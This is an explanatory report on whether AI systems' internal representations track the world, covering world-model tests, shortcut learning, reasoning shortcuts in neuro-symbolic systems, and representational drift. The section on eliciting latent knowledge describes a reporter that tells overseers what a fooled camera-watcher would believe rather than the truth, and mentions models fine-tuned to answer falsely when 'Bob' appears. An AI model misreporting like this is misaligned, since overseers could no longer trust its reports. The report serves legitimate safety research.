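Vafa and colleagues also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall, so by these measures it has almost fully recovered the game. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Li and colleagues had found a smaller difference with their probe, whose error rate in the best layer was 1.7 percent for the random-games version and 9.4 percent for the championship version.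 Vafa and colleagues confirmed the larger difference by replacing a tenth of each version's moves with other legal ones. The championship version then finished at most 5 percent of its games without an illegal move, compared with at least 97 percent for the random-games version.

However, compression and distinction compare both versions with the rules of the game, while the championship version learned to predict what experts would play, and experts avoid many legal moves. Earlier moves may also reveal how good the players are, which would justify different predictions for the same board. The forced moves are better evidence that something was wrong, because an illegal move is a mistake whether the model is judged against the rules or against expert play.

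"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tested eight general-purpose language models with a puzzle about three people and three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fully determined the seating. But when two lists of statements left the same arrangements possible, it judged the sampled further statements consistently only 21 percent of the time, a compression score of 0.21. The highest compression score was 0.53, for the 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, and no model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a model can solve a puzzle without consistently tracking what the clues imply.

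### Orbits and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler accurately described the paths of the planets in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with laws that apply to much else. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned such laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays where it is.

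The researchers tested how the network learns something new. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They created 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples of some simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. A network that organizes orbits by their Newtonian state should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

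They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. According to Newton, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true states recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

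A planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass, so training on paths does little to make a network represent that mass. The comparison method received the mass directly, and this difference might explain the result. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does depend on both. The formula was still wrong, with the force proportional to m₁/eʳ, so it is hard to attribute the result to missing information. The network may still represent something close to Newton's state in a form that a short round of fine-tuning doesn't use.

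The same study returned to Othello and found that networks tend to treat different boards alike if they allow the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards often had wrong discs but the correct set of legal moves. These networks are missing distinctions that their training never required. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues. An error rate of 1.7 percent per square is about one wrong square per board, so a probe can be right about nearly every disc while most boards contain a mistake.

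Training on moves still taught the networks a good deal about the board. A GPT-type network fine-tuned to identify which color had more discs was right 95.6 percent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4 percent if it had not. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits. That network had much less to discover because its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

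Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller trial on three general-purpose models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions along a planet's path and the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the other 440. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to work that out too. All three surely had Newton's law in their training data, and the trial shows that they didn't apply it unprompted. It is little evidence of how newer models would do, or of how these three would handle a plainly stated physics problem.

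### Consistency in current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently current models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question several times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, and they succeeded at least once in every group. But they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

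The results show that the best models rarely lack an ability altogether, but they don't show what goes wrong inside the models. When a model answers the same question about the same picture twice, its initial processing of the picture should be nearly identical both times. The answers diverge later because the model chooses its words partly at random. The model might have represented the steam correctly and then made an error in counting, or its representation of the steam might have been too vague to settle the answer. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. These findings make a vague or incorrect representation of the picture more likely, although they aren't direct evidence of one.

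Consistency tests can also miss mistakes that a model makes every time. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, the eight models tested before the newer GPT-6-Astra was added all failed the same 461 of its 2,876 questions in each of three attempts. Different models also tend to fail for the same reasons. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and traced 53 percent to perception. On a task that at least five models failed, typically 80 percent of the failures had the same cause. Comparing models with one another would therefore not reliably expose their errors.

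The two most common causes were missing a decisive visual clue, at 21 percent, and misidentifying an object, person or role, at 20 percent. When the model missed a clue, it may have never represented the clue, or it may have represented it but failed to use it. Researchers with access to the activations could train a probe to look for the clue. If they found it, they could strengthen the relevant activations and see whether the answer improved. A sharper picture would help only if the model had not represented the clue.

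### Reading states that a model does not report

Looking inside models has become more urgent for developers because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. As this ability grows, a model's written reasoning reveals less about the states it acts on. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks' mechanisms, now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind in December 2025, describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

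Lindsey's update is good evidence that developers need to read activations directly, but it doesn't measure how accurately the activations represent the world. As with the probes meant to catch lies, even a perfect readout of a model's internal states would reveal a mistake only if someone compared it with the world.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one tool for this work, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. An improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group and learns to give less weight to groups with poor readouts. In preliminary tests, this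 version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Unlike an Othello probe, such a lens doesn't require researchers to choose in advance which property to look for, so it could reveal a mistaken step that nobody had thought to test. But its output is in words, so the disjunction problem still applies. If the lens produced "horse" for a picture of a cow at night, the word alone would not show whether the state meant "horse" or "horse or cow at night". Researchers could change the activations and observe what the model then infers about the animal, which would help them decide between the two meanings.

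## Why it is hard to build a representation that means what was intended

When engineers design a representation by hand, as with the warehouse robot's codebook, they decide what each state stands for, but it is hard to choose categories that fit a world they can't fully foresee. With a trained network, they also lose control of what each state stands for, because training rewards right answers, and states that stand for quite different things can produce the same answers.

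### The moonrise at Thule

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat didn't believe it because the system was new, international tensions were fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not predicted.

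Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether program verification could have prevented the alarm. In verification, computer scientists write a specification that describes what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the program does it. Smith argued that this would not have helped:

1. To write a program about anything, designers first adopt a model of it, which keeps some details and ignores others.
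2. They write both the program and the specification in the terms of that model.
3. The proof shows that the program and the specification agree.
4. No step of the proof compares the model with the world.
5. The program nevertheless acts in the world, so it can be proved correct and still fail because of something the model left out.

Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". A simulation has the same limit, because its designers also build it from a model.

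A more careful specification helps only up to a point. Smith describes a program that must find two numbers whose product is a given number C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer rules out 1 as an answer, the program could still return −1 and −14. Factoring is at least precisely defined, whereas a contract for a refrigerator would have to cover temperature, price and size, and also state that the refrigerator must not throw objects at people who open the door. Human readers supply such conditions from common sense.

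Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, defends verification by comparing it to physics, where Newton also proved theorems about a mathematical model and physicists use such models to make predictions they can check. This defense is fair, but it relies on the checking, which Smith says a proof leaves out. Smith accepts that attempts at proof uncover many bugs, and points out that people usually trust a program because it has worked for a long time in its real setting. Smith was worried about missile defense, which nobody could test realistically. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, later wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If so, most of the danger lies in the requirements, which a proof takes as given.

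### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2019) reported from the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software then changed its classification to "other", alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and switched to "bicycle", back to "other", and finally to "bicycle" again.

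These changes mattered because the software normally predicted an object's movement from its recent positions and from assumptions about what objects of its class tend to do. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and at first treated the object as standing still. When a class lasted long enough for the software to build a new track, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane, but Herzberg was crossing it. The system recognized a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

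The software had a category for pedestrians, but not for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog, 2019), so even classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian might not have produced the right prediction. This was a forced error in Cummins's sense, like the one at Thule, because the scheme had no element for what was there. A second design choice made the problem worse, because the software's record of her movement depended on a category that it kept revising, even though the sensors located her well enough.

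It might have been possible to prove that the car always brakes for objects it predicts will enter its path, but that proof would not have saved the pedestrian. The car's representation was only one factor in the crash. A human operator was there to catch such mistakes, and the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticized Uber's safety practices.

### Shortcut features

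Engineers can't list every category that a road or a warehouse will require, so they train networks on examples. A network may learn a shortcut feature, a property that goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't the one the engineers intended. The red bins that always held bolts are an example. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, mention networks that relied on watermarks, picture backgrounds, or text printed in X-ray scans. Since the shortcut scores as well in training as the intended property, the network will probably learn whichever is easier.

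One way to find shortcuts is to remove the information that a task is supposed to require. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three models that answer questions about pictures by asking them the same questions without the pictures. Many of the scores that did not drop came from models giving one constant answer that happened to match a common label. Researchers have known about this behavior for years, and *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) cites many studies that still find it in modern systems.

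The shortcut can also lie in how the network uses what it perceives. A model shown a blue banana and asked its color may answer "yellow". *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that their activations clearly carried the visual information even when the answer followed the expectation. Retraining such a model to see better would be a poor remedy, because its representation of the banana's color may be accurate and the fault lies in how later layers weigh it against what bananas are usually like.

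### Factors that mix

Labels can reward a shortcut, so some researchers hoped to do without them. They trained networks to compress pictures into a few numbers and rebuild the pictures from those numbers. Ideally, each number would stand for one real factor, such as a bin's position or size, a property called disentanglement. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabeled data alone cannot ensure disentanglement.

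A simple case shows why. Let x be a bin's position and y its size, and suppose that the two are independent and that each follows the same standard bell curve. Now define

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

Then u and v are also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. Anyone who knows u and v can recover x and y, so a network can rebuild every picture equally well from either pair. But changing only the size now changes both u and v. No one can tell from any number of pictures whether the network has learned x and y or u and v, because both pairs would produce exactly the same pictures. The proof extends this to other distributions and shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist whenever there are at least two independent factors.

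The researchers also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven data sets. The random starting point and the settings affected the result more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without labels. The proof doesn't cover networks with helpful assumptions built in, or data with extra structure. For example, pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors can reveal which changes belong together. But engineers have to supply that structure, which takes some knowledge of the factors they want.

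### Concepts that carry extra information

The design of a concept bottleneck model is meant to guarantee that its internal states are meaningful. The network first gives a value to each of several named concepts, and a simpler final layer computes the answer from those values alone. People label the concepts during training, so they can later read the values and correct them.

The labels make a state track its concept, but they don't stop it from also tracking something else. Suppose one concept is "red bin", with values from 0 to 1, and the final layer must decide whether a bin holds bolts or washers. The network might output 0.93 for red bins of bolts and 0.97 for red bins of washers. A person correctly reads both values as "red", but the final layer can use the small difference to tell bolts from washers. Researchers call this leakage. It makes explanations incomplete, since the robot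 appears to decide by color when it is using something else. It also makes corrections risky, because a worker who changes 0.93 to 1 erases the hidden information.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 closes this channel, but it also removes legitimate uncertainty and often makes the answers worse, especially if the list of concepts was too short for the task. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that training the concepts separately from the final answer doesn't fully prevent leakage. A probability for "red" depends on the whole picture, so it may reflect other properties even when training doesn't reward this. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that these models remain prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce.

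### A reasoning shortcut, case by case

Concept labels are expensive, so engineers often leave them out and supply a rule instead. In these systems, called neuro-symbolic, a network turns a picture into concepts, a fixed logical rule turns the concepts into an answer, and training adjusts the network until the answers are right. However, a correct rule does not guarantee that the concepts will mean what their names suggest.

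Suppose a car must stop if it meets a red light or a pedestrian, and its network has swapped the two. Its "red light" state responds to pedestrians, and its "pedestrian" state responds to red lights. Later, engineers reuse these concepts for a new task that depends only on pedestrians, such as sounding a warning for people on the road.

| In the picture | Concepts the network outputs | Stop? Correct / network | Sound the warning? Correct / network |
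|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | No / No | No / No |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Yes / Yes | No / **Yes** |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Yes / Yes | Yes / **No** |
| Both | Both | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |

The network is right in all four cases of the first task and wrong in two of the four cases of the second. The table lists every possible combination, so more data of the same kind would not help. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. Unlike the red bins case, it requires no misleading coincidence in the training pictures. The symmetry of the rule is enough, because "red light or pedestrian" is true exactly when "pedestrian or red light" is true.

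Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how to count such shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network outputs, and β the rule. Training cannot distinguish α from the intended network if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

In the traffic example, "neither" is the only combination that leads to "go", so the network must output it correctly. The other three combinations all lead to "stop", so the network can output any of those three for each of them and still give the right answer. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 networks with perfect answers, of which one is the intended network and 26 are shortcuts. If the training data never show a red light and a pedestrian together, the network can output any of the four combinations for that case, and the number of shortcuts rises to 35.

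Adding the warning task to the training rules out the swap but leaves three shortcuts. Two combinations, "pedestrian only" and "both", still require the same pair of answers, so the network may confuse them. For example, it could miss every red light that appears with a pedestrian. A third task that depends on the red light alone would remove the remaining shortcuts.

Marconato and colleagues connect the problem to Harnad's 1990 distinction between discriminating and identifying. A system discriminates if it gives different things different symbols, and it identifies if each symbol is the right one. The swapped network discriminates perfectly but fails to identify. In this report's terms, a state is named for its intended target, but training determines its content.

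The names can also mislead a verifier. Engineers might prove that a car never drives on while its "pedestrian" state is active, and the proof would hold for the swapped network. Suppose they then put that network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. The ambulance would stop for a red light at an empty crossing and drive on when it saw a pedestrian.

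### How often it happens

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic methods on simple puzzles whose training data included every combination of concepts. In one, the system had to work out whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd. They trained 30 networks with near-perfect answers for each method, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. When they made the networks process each bit separately, none did. Separate processing was not enough in another test, in which the networks had to add two handwritten digits but saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One method scored 99.3 for its sums and 0.2 for recognizing the digits. (These are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as the best.)

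The most realistic test used pictures from real driving, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Without concept labels, the system scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Part of the problem was that annotators had marked many of the concepts needed for turning left as absent when they were present, so the networks learned to leave them out.

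The problem is worse if the system also has to learn the rule. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied systems that determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. For digits from 0 to 4, they counted 64 shortcuts when the rule was fixed and about 100,000 when it was not. A wrong rule and wrong concepts can together produce correct answers. For example, a system might reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This works for two even digits, for two odd digits, and for an odd digit followed by an even one. If the training data contain only those cases, the system makes no errors in training, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

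A concept bottleneck model trained on data with this gap was tested on the missing pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.01 with no extra labels, 0.40 with labels for all the concepts, and 0.97 with labels for both the concepts and the rule. Even the model trained with both kinds of labels had not fully learned the intended rule.

### What the remedies cost

The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, updated in August 2026, compares about ten remedies. Here is how the main ones apply to the network that swaps red lights and pedestrians.

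| Remedy | Does it rule out the swap? | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Yes | Expensive, and in the worst case people must label every combination |
| Train on further tasks | Yes, if a task treats the two concepts differently | Needs labels for each task, and suitable tasks are hard to find |
| Add to the rule, for instance that red and green lights never appear together | Yes, if some pictures show a pedestrian and a green light | Needs an expert, and some rules, such as addition, leave nothing to add |
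| Give a few labeled examples of each concept | Yes, if the concepts form separate clusters in the network | Fails for concepts without a clear visual form |
| Process each object separately | Yes, if something already separates lights from people | Needs outlines of the objects, from people or from another network |
| Make the network rebuild the picture | No, because the swapped concepts keep all the information | Needs a second network, and works badly on complex scenes |
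| Reward varied use of the concepts | No | Cheap, but without guarantees |

The remedies that rule out the swap all add information from a person, another task or another network about which concept is which. The last two prevent a different failure, in which a network merges several concepts into one. No remedy that researchers have tried on the driving pictures removed every shortcut.

Engineers can also make a system's uncertainty about its concepts visible. A method called bears trains five to ten networks that all give correct answers, while pushing them to learn different concepts. If one network swaps red lights and pedestrians and another doesn't, the average of their predictions is uncertain about both, but the networks still agree about green lights. This doesn't remove the shortcut, but it shows users which concepts to distrust and engineers which to label first.

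Newer methods make it easier to learn the intended meanings in simple settings. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses a single labeled example of each concept to choose between possible interpretations. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, matched each output of the network to exactly one logical statement and found far fewer shortcuts on tasks with handwritten digits. Neither result shows that the method will work in a complex setting such as a busy street.

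Checking a task for shortcuts in advance is also hard in general. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do either quickly in every case. Engineers can still check small tasks and use existing tools to estimate the number of shortcuts in larger ones.

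Large models trained on pictures and captions may avoid some of these mistakes, because millions of captions distinguish people from traffic lights. These models are probably the cheapest source of concept labels now, but Marconato and colleagues warn that the models still misjudge some basic visual concepts, so their labels add new errors. Finding cheap remedies with guarantees remains an open problem.

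### A goal stated in an outdated model

Even a concept that means what its designers intended can lose its connection to the world when the system improves its model. Suppose engineers tell the warehouse robot to keep shelf 7 full, and its map has one row for each shelf. The robot later learns a better map that tracks every bin and has no entries for shelves, so its goal refers to something the new map doesn't contain. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model represents.

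De Blanc proposed translating between the models. The system searches for a mapping from the new model's states to the old model's states that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible, then applies the old goal to the translated states. For example, if the bins on a certain stretch of the floor change the way the old map predicted for shelf 7, the robot can treat that stretch as shelf 7.

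Translating the goal this way is a sensible start because no person has to rewrite it. But the translation preserves the model's predictions, which may not be what mattered about the goal. If two shelves fill and empty in the same pattern, two translations fit equally well, for the same reason that structure alone couldn't distinguish red from yellow. Even if a translation maps everything successfully, the new model might reveal a distinction that the people who wrote the goal never considered, such as between bins full of usable bolts and bins full of broken ones. The robot then needs information about what those people would have wanted, which the old model doesn't contain.

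### Reporting the facts or what people would believe

One might leave the goal aside and ask the system what it knows. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a California nonprofit, described why this is hard and called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge". ARC imagined a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defenses and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal model may include the theft, while people watching the camera feed still see a diamond.

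The developers train a second component, the reporter, to read the system's internal states and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They reward answers that match their own. This training could produce either a direct translator, which reports whether the diamond is there according to the system's internal model, or a human simulator, which reports what a person looking at the camera would believe.

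| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | Developers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, fake picture on camera | No | **Yes** | Yes, if the picture fools them |

If the developers train only on the first two kinds of case, the reporters score equally well. If they include the third kind without noticing the fake, training penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly. The lighthouse example has the same ambiguity between a fact and what people believe about it, but here the difference determines whether anyone learns of the theft.

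ARC examined many ways to favor the translator and looked for a case in which each would fail. For example, developers could prefer the simpler reporter. But if the system's model differs greatly from people's, a translator might have to be very complicated, while a simulator could reuse what the system already knows about human beliefs. Developers could also use other AI systems to help inform the judges, but some fakes might still fool them. ARC then ran a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in prizes, but no proposal solved the problem.

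In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations, without any labels, for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as truth does. But a particular person's beliefs also have this property. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the method's score can't single out truth, and in one experiment the method picked up the opinions of a fictional character named Alice.

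Probes trained on labels have done better. Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes on prompts without it. On the "Bob" prompts, the best probes recovered 89 percent of the difference in accuracy between truthful and untruthful conditions. Together with the blue banana experiment, this is good evidence that models often contain the right information when they give the wrong answer. But people knew the true answers in both experiments, so neither reproduces the case in which nobody can detect the fake.

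In ARC's later approach, developers would check whether the prediction of a visible diamond arose for the usual reasons, rather than try to translate the system's internal states. A picture of the diamond in front of the camera would produce the same prediction for a different reason, and this would trigger an alarm. The approach requires a precise account of what counts as the reason for a network's output, and it could also trigger alarms in situations that are new but harmless.

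As of 2026, the problem as ARC posed it remains open. Labels work for traffic lights because a person can look at a photograph and tell a light from a pedestrian. Labels are missing in the third row of the vault table, where the developers would need them most. The developers could get a few by sending a guard into the vault on randomly chosen nights, as long as the thief can't predict the visits and the guard can tell a diamond from glass.

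## How representations drift over time and what keeps them on target

Even if every state in the warehouse robot means what the engineers intended on the day they install it, the states can later drift from their targets. The world may change while the representation stays the same, as when staff move a shelf. The vehicle (the pattern of activity that carries the content) may change while the content stays the same, leaving the parts that read it set up for the old pattern. Or the content may change, so that the same word or pattern comes to stand for something else. Each change calls for a different repair, but a system often cannot detect which one has happened.

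### An estimate that falls behind

Suppose a cold store starts at 0 degrees and warms by 0.1 degrees an hour. Every hour, a controller reads a thermometer whose readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The designers assumed that the temperature is constant, so the controller averages all its readings. If they were right, this would be the best method, because the random errors would tend to cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of 1/√n degrees after n readings.

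After 100 hours the room is at 10 degrees. The expected average is

(0.1 + 0.2 + … + 10) / 100 = 5.05

so the expected error is 4.95 degrees. But the controller reports an uncertainty of 1/√100, or 0.1. It is about 50 times further off than that figure suggests, and more readings won't rescue it, because each one counts for less than the one before. Engineers call this filter divergence. A filter is a procedure that estimates a state from noisy readings, and it diverges when its real error grows while the uncertainty it reports stays small. The Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation, behaves just like this average if its designers tell it that the state never changes.

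The remedies all cost something. The table gives the expected results after 100 hours.

| Method | Error caused by the warming | Random error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Average all 100 readings | 4.95 | 0.10 |
| Average the last 10 readings | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Fit a straight line to all 100 readings | 0 | 0.20 |
| Use only the latest reading | 0 | 1.00 |

Forgetting old readings keeps the estimate close to the truth but makes it noisier, and the noise remains even if the temperature never changes again. In a Kalman filter, engineers get a similar effect by adding "process noise", an allowance for changes that the model doesn't predict.

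Fitting a line replaces one assumption with another, that the temperature changes at a constant rate. Suppose someone repairs the cooling at hour 100 and the room then stays at 10 degrees. At hour 200, a line through all the readings gives an expected estimate of about 12.5 degrees, with a reported uncertainty of only 0.14, so the filter has diverged again.

A third remedy is to compare each new reading with the estimate made before it arrived. If the assumptions are right, the gap should usually be about 1 degree. In the warming room the average gap reaches 3 degrees at hour 60 and 5 degrees at hour 100, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would catch the problem. It would also go off about once in 370 readings when nothing was wrong.

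The alarm isn't enough to identify what went wrong. Suppose the room stays at 0 degrees and the thermometer drifts upward by 0.1 degrees an hour. The readings would be the same as if the room were warming, but the full average would be off by 5.05 degrees and the average of the last ten by 9.55. Averaging only the recent readings therefore reduces the error when the room is warming but increases it when the thermometer is drifting. The controller needs a second source of information, such as another thermometer, to distinguish the two cases.

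### Concept drift

Classifiers have a similar problem after deployment. A classifier learns which answer y goes with an input x, and concept drift is a change in that relationship, P(y | x), over time. For example, if a supplier starts packing washers in the red bins that used to hold bolts, the correct label for a photograph of a red bin changes from "bolts" to "washers". Concept drift differs from a change in the inputs themselves, P(x), such as when a new lamp makes every photograph yellower. Concept drift constantly affects spam filters and fraud detectors because spammers and fraudsters change their methods.

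A program that monitors only the photographs would not detect the washers, because the red bins look the same as before and the classifier's confidence would not change. Someone has to check the classifier's answers against the bins. If it normally gets 5 bins in 100 wrong and now gets 15 wrong, a clerk who opens 100 bins will probably notice. When the right answer arrives late, as with a loan that may fail years after a bank grants it, the classifier can be wrong for a long time before anyone can tell. Retraining on recent examples helps, but like a short average, it uses fewer examples and gives noisier results.

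People also use the term when the standard changes but the world doesn't. Suppose the warehouse used to call a part heavy if it weighed more than 25 kilograms, and has now lowered the threshold to 20. The classifier still sorts parts correctly by the old threshold, but its users need the new one. The fix is to relabel the old examples, and collecting new photographs with the old labels wouldn't help.

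### Codes that change while behavior stays the same

The neural activity that represents something can change even when the task and the animal's behavior don't, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Laura Driscoll and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in mice that had already learned to run a virtual maze. The neurons were in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps guide movement, and many fired only when the mouse was at a particular place. Of the neurons most strongly tuned to a location, 60 percent changed their tuning within two weeks and 80 percent within 30 days, though the mice ran the maze about as well as before.

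Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, asked how the rest of the brain could keep reading such a code. They fitted decoders, formulas that weigh and add the neurons' activity to recover the mouse's position, speed and heading. A decoder fitted on one day did worse on other days, and the further apart the days were, the worse it did. The researchers found that the drift was partly confined to aspects of the activity that other brain areas ignore, where it would not matter to the mouse. A single decoder fitted to many days did only slightly worse than a fresh one for each day, and clearly better than it would have if the neurons had drifted at random. But some of the drift reached the activity that carries position. Letting the decoder's weights change by roughly 12 to 25 percent per session was enough to compensate.

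Their simulated neuron could make such adjustments with a simple learning rule, but the rule requires an error signal, the difference between the neuron's estimate and the mouse's true position. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, studied the harder case in which a reader gets no such signal after the first day. It receives only the activity of other neurons, so when that activity changes, the reader, like the controller in the cold store, must determine whether the outside world or the code has changed.

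The simulated reader relies on the fact that neurons tuned to similar directions tend to fire together. If one neuron starts firing with a different group, its tuning has probably changed. These correlations show only how the neurons are tuned relative to one another, so they would stay the same if every neuron's preferred direction rotated by the same angle, just as rotating a color space preserves all the relations between colors. The reader therefore has to start from its estimate for the previous day and assume something about how neurons drift.

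Sudden jumps by a few neurons are easier to follow than small changes in all of them, because small changes are easy to mistake for noise. A reader has to correct enough to keep up with real changes without also following the noise. In two sets of recordings from mice, Micou and O'Leary found more sudden jumps than a random walk of small steps would produce. Such jumps would help the kind of reader they describe, but they don't claim to have shown that the brain contains one.

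Researchers disagree about why codes drift. *Stability through plasticity* describes drift as movement among network states that all produce the same behavior. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reviews several proposals, including noisy learning among equally good solutions, a slow shift toward codes that use fewer active neurons, and the overwriting of connections as an animal stores new memories. According to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, part of the effect comes from changes in how animals take in what is in front of them, which would mean that some apparent drift reflects changes in input rather than in the code.

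This drift need not produce a false representation. As long as the downstream readers adjust, the new activity patterns carry the same content as the old ones and the mouse still turns the right way. A reader that stopped adjusting would get the mouse's position in the maze wrong, even though no single neuron had malfunctioned.

### Words that drift when only success counts

A representation's content can change when training rewards two systems for cooperating and nothing ties their words to ordinary usage. Suppose one robot tells another which way to turn, and engineers reward the pair whenever the second robot reaches its destination. If the first robot starts saying "left" to mean right and the second learns to read it that way, they succeed as often as before. With three words and three things to say, six codes work equally well, and only one matches English usage.

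Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela showed in 2019 that systems that start out with good English can drift away from it during further training. One program translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The researchers trained the pair further and rewarded them only for the quality of the German. The German improved, but the English in the middle became less like ordinary English, a change researchers call language drift. A reward for fluent English preserved the grammar, but fluent sentences can still mean the wrong thing. The best results came from combining that reward with a task that tied the English to pictures.

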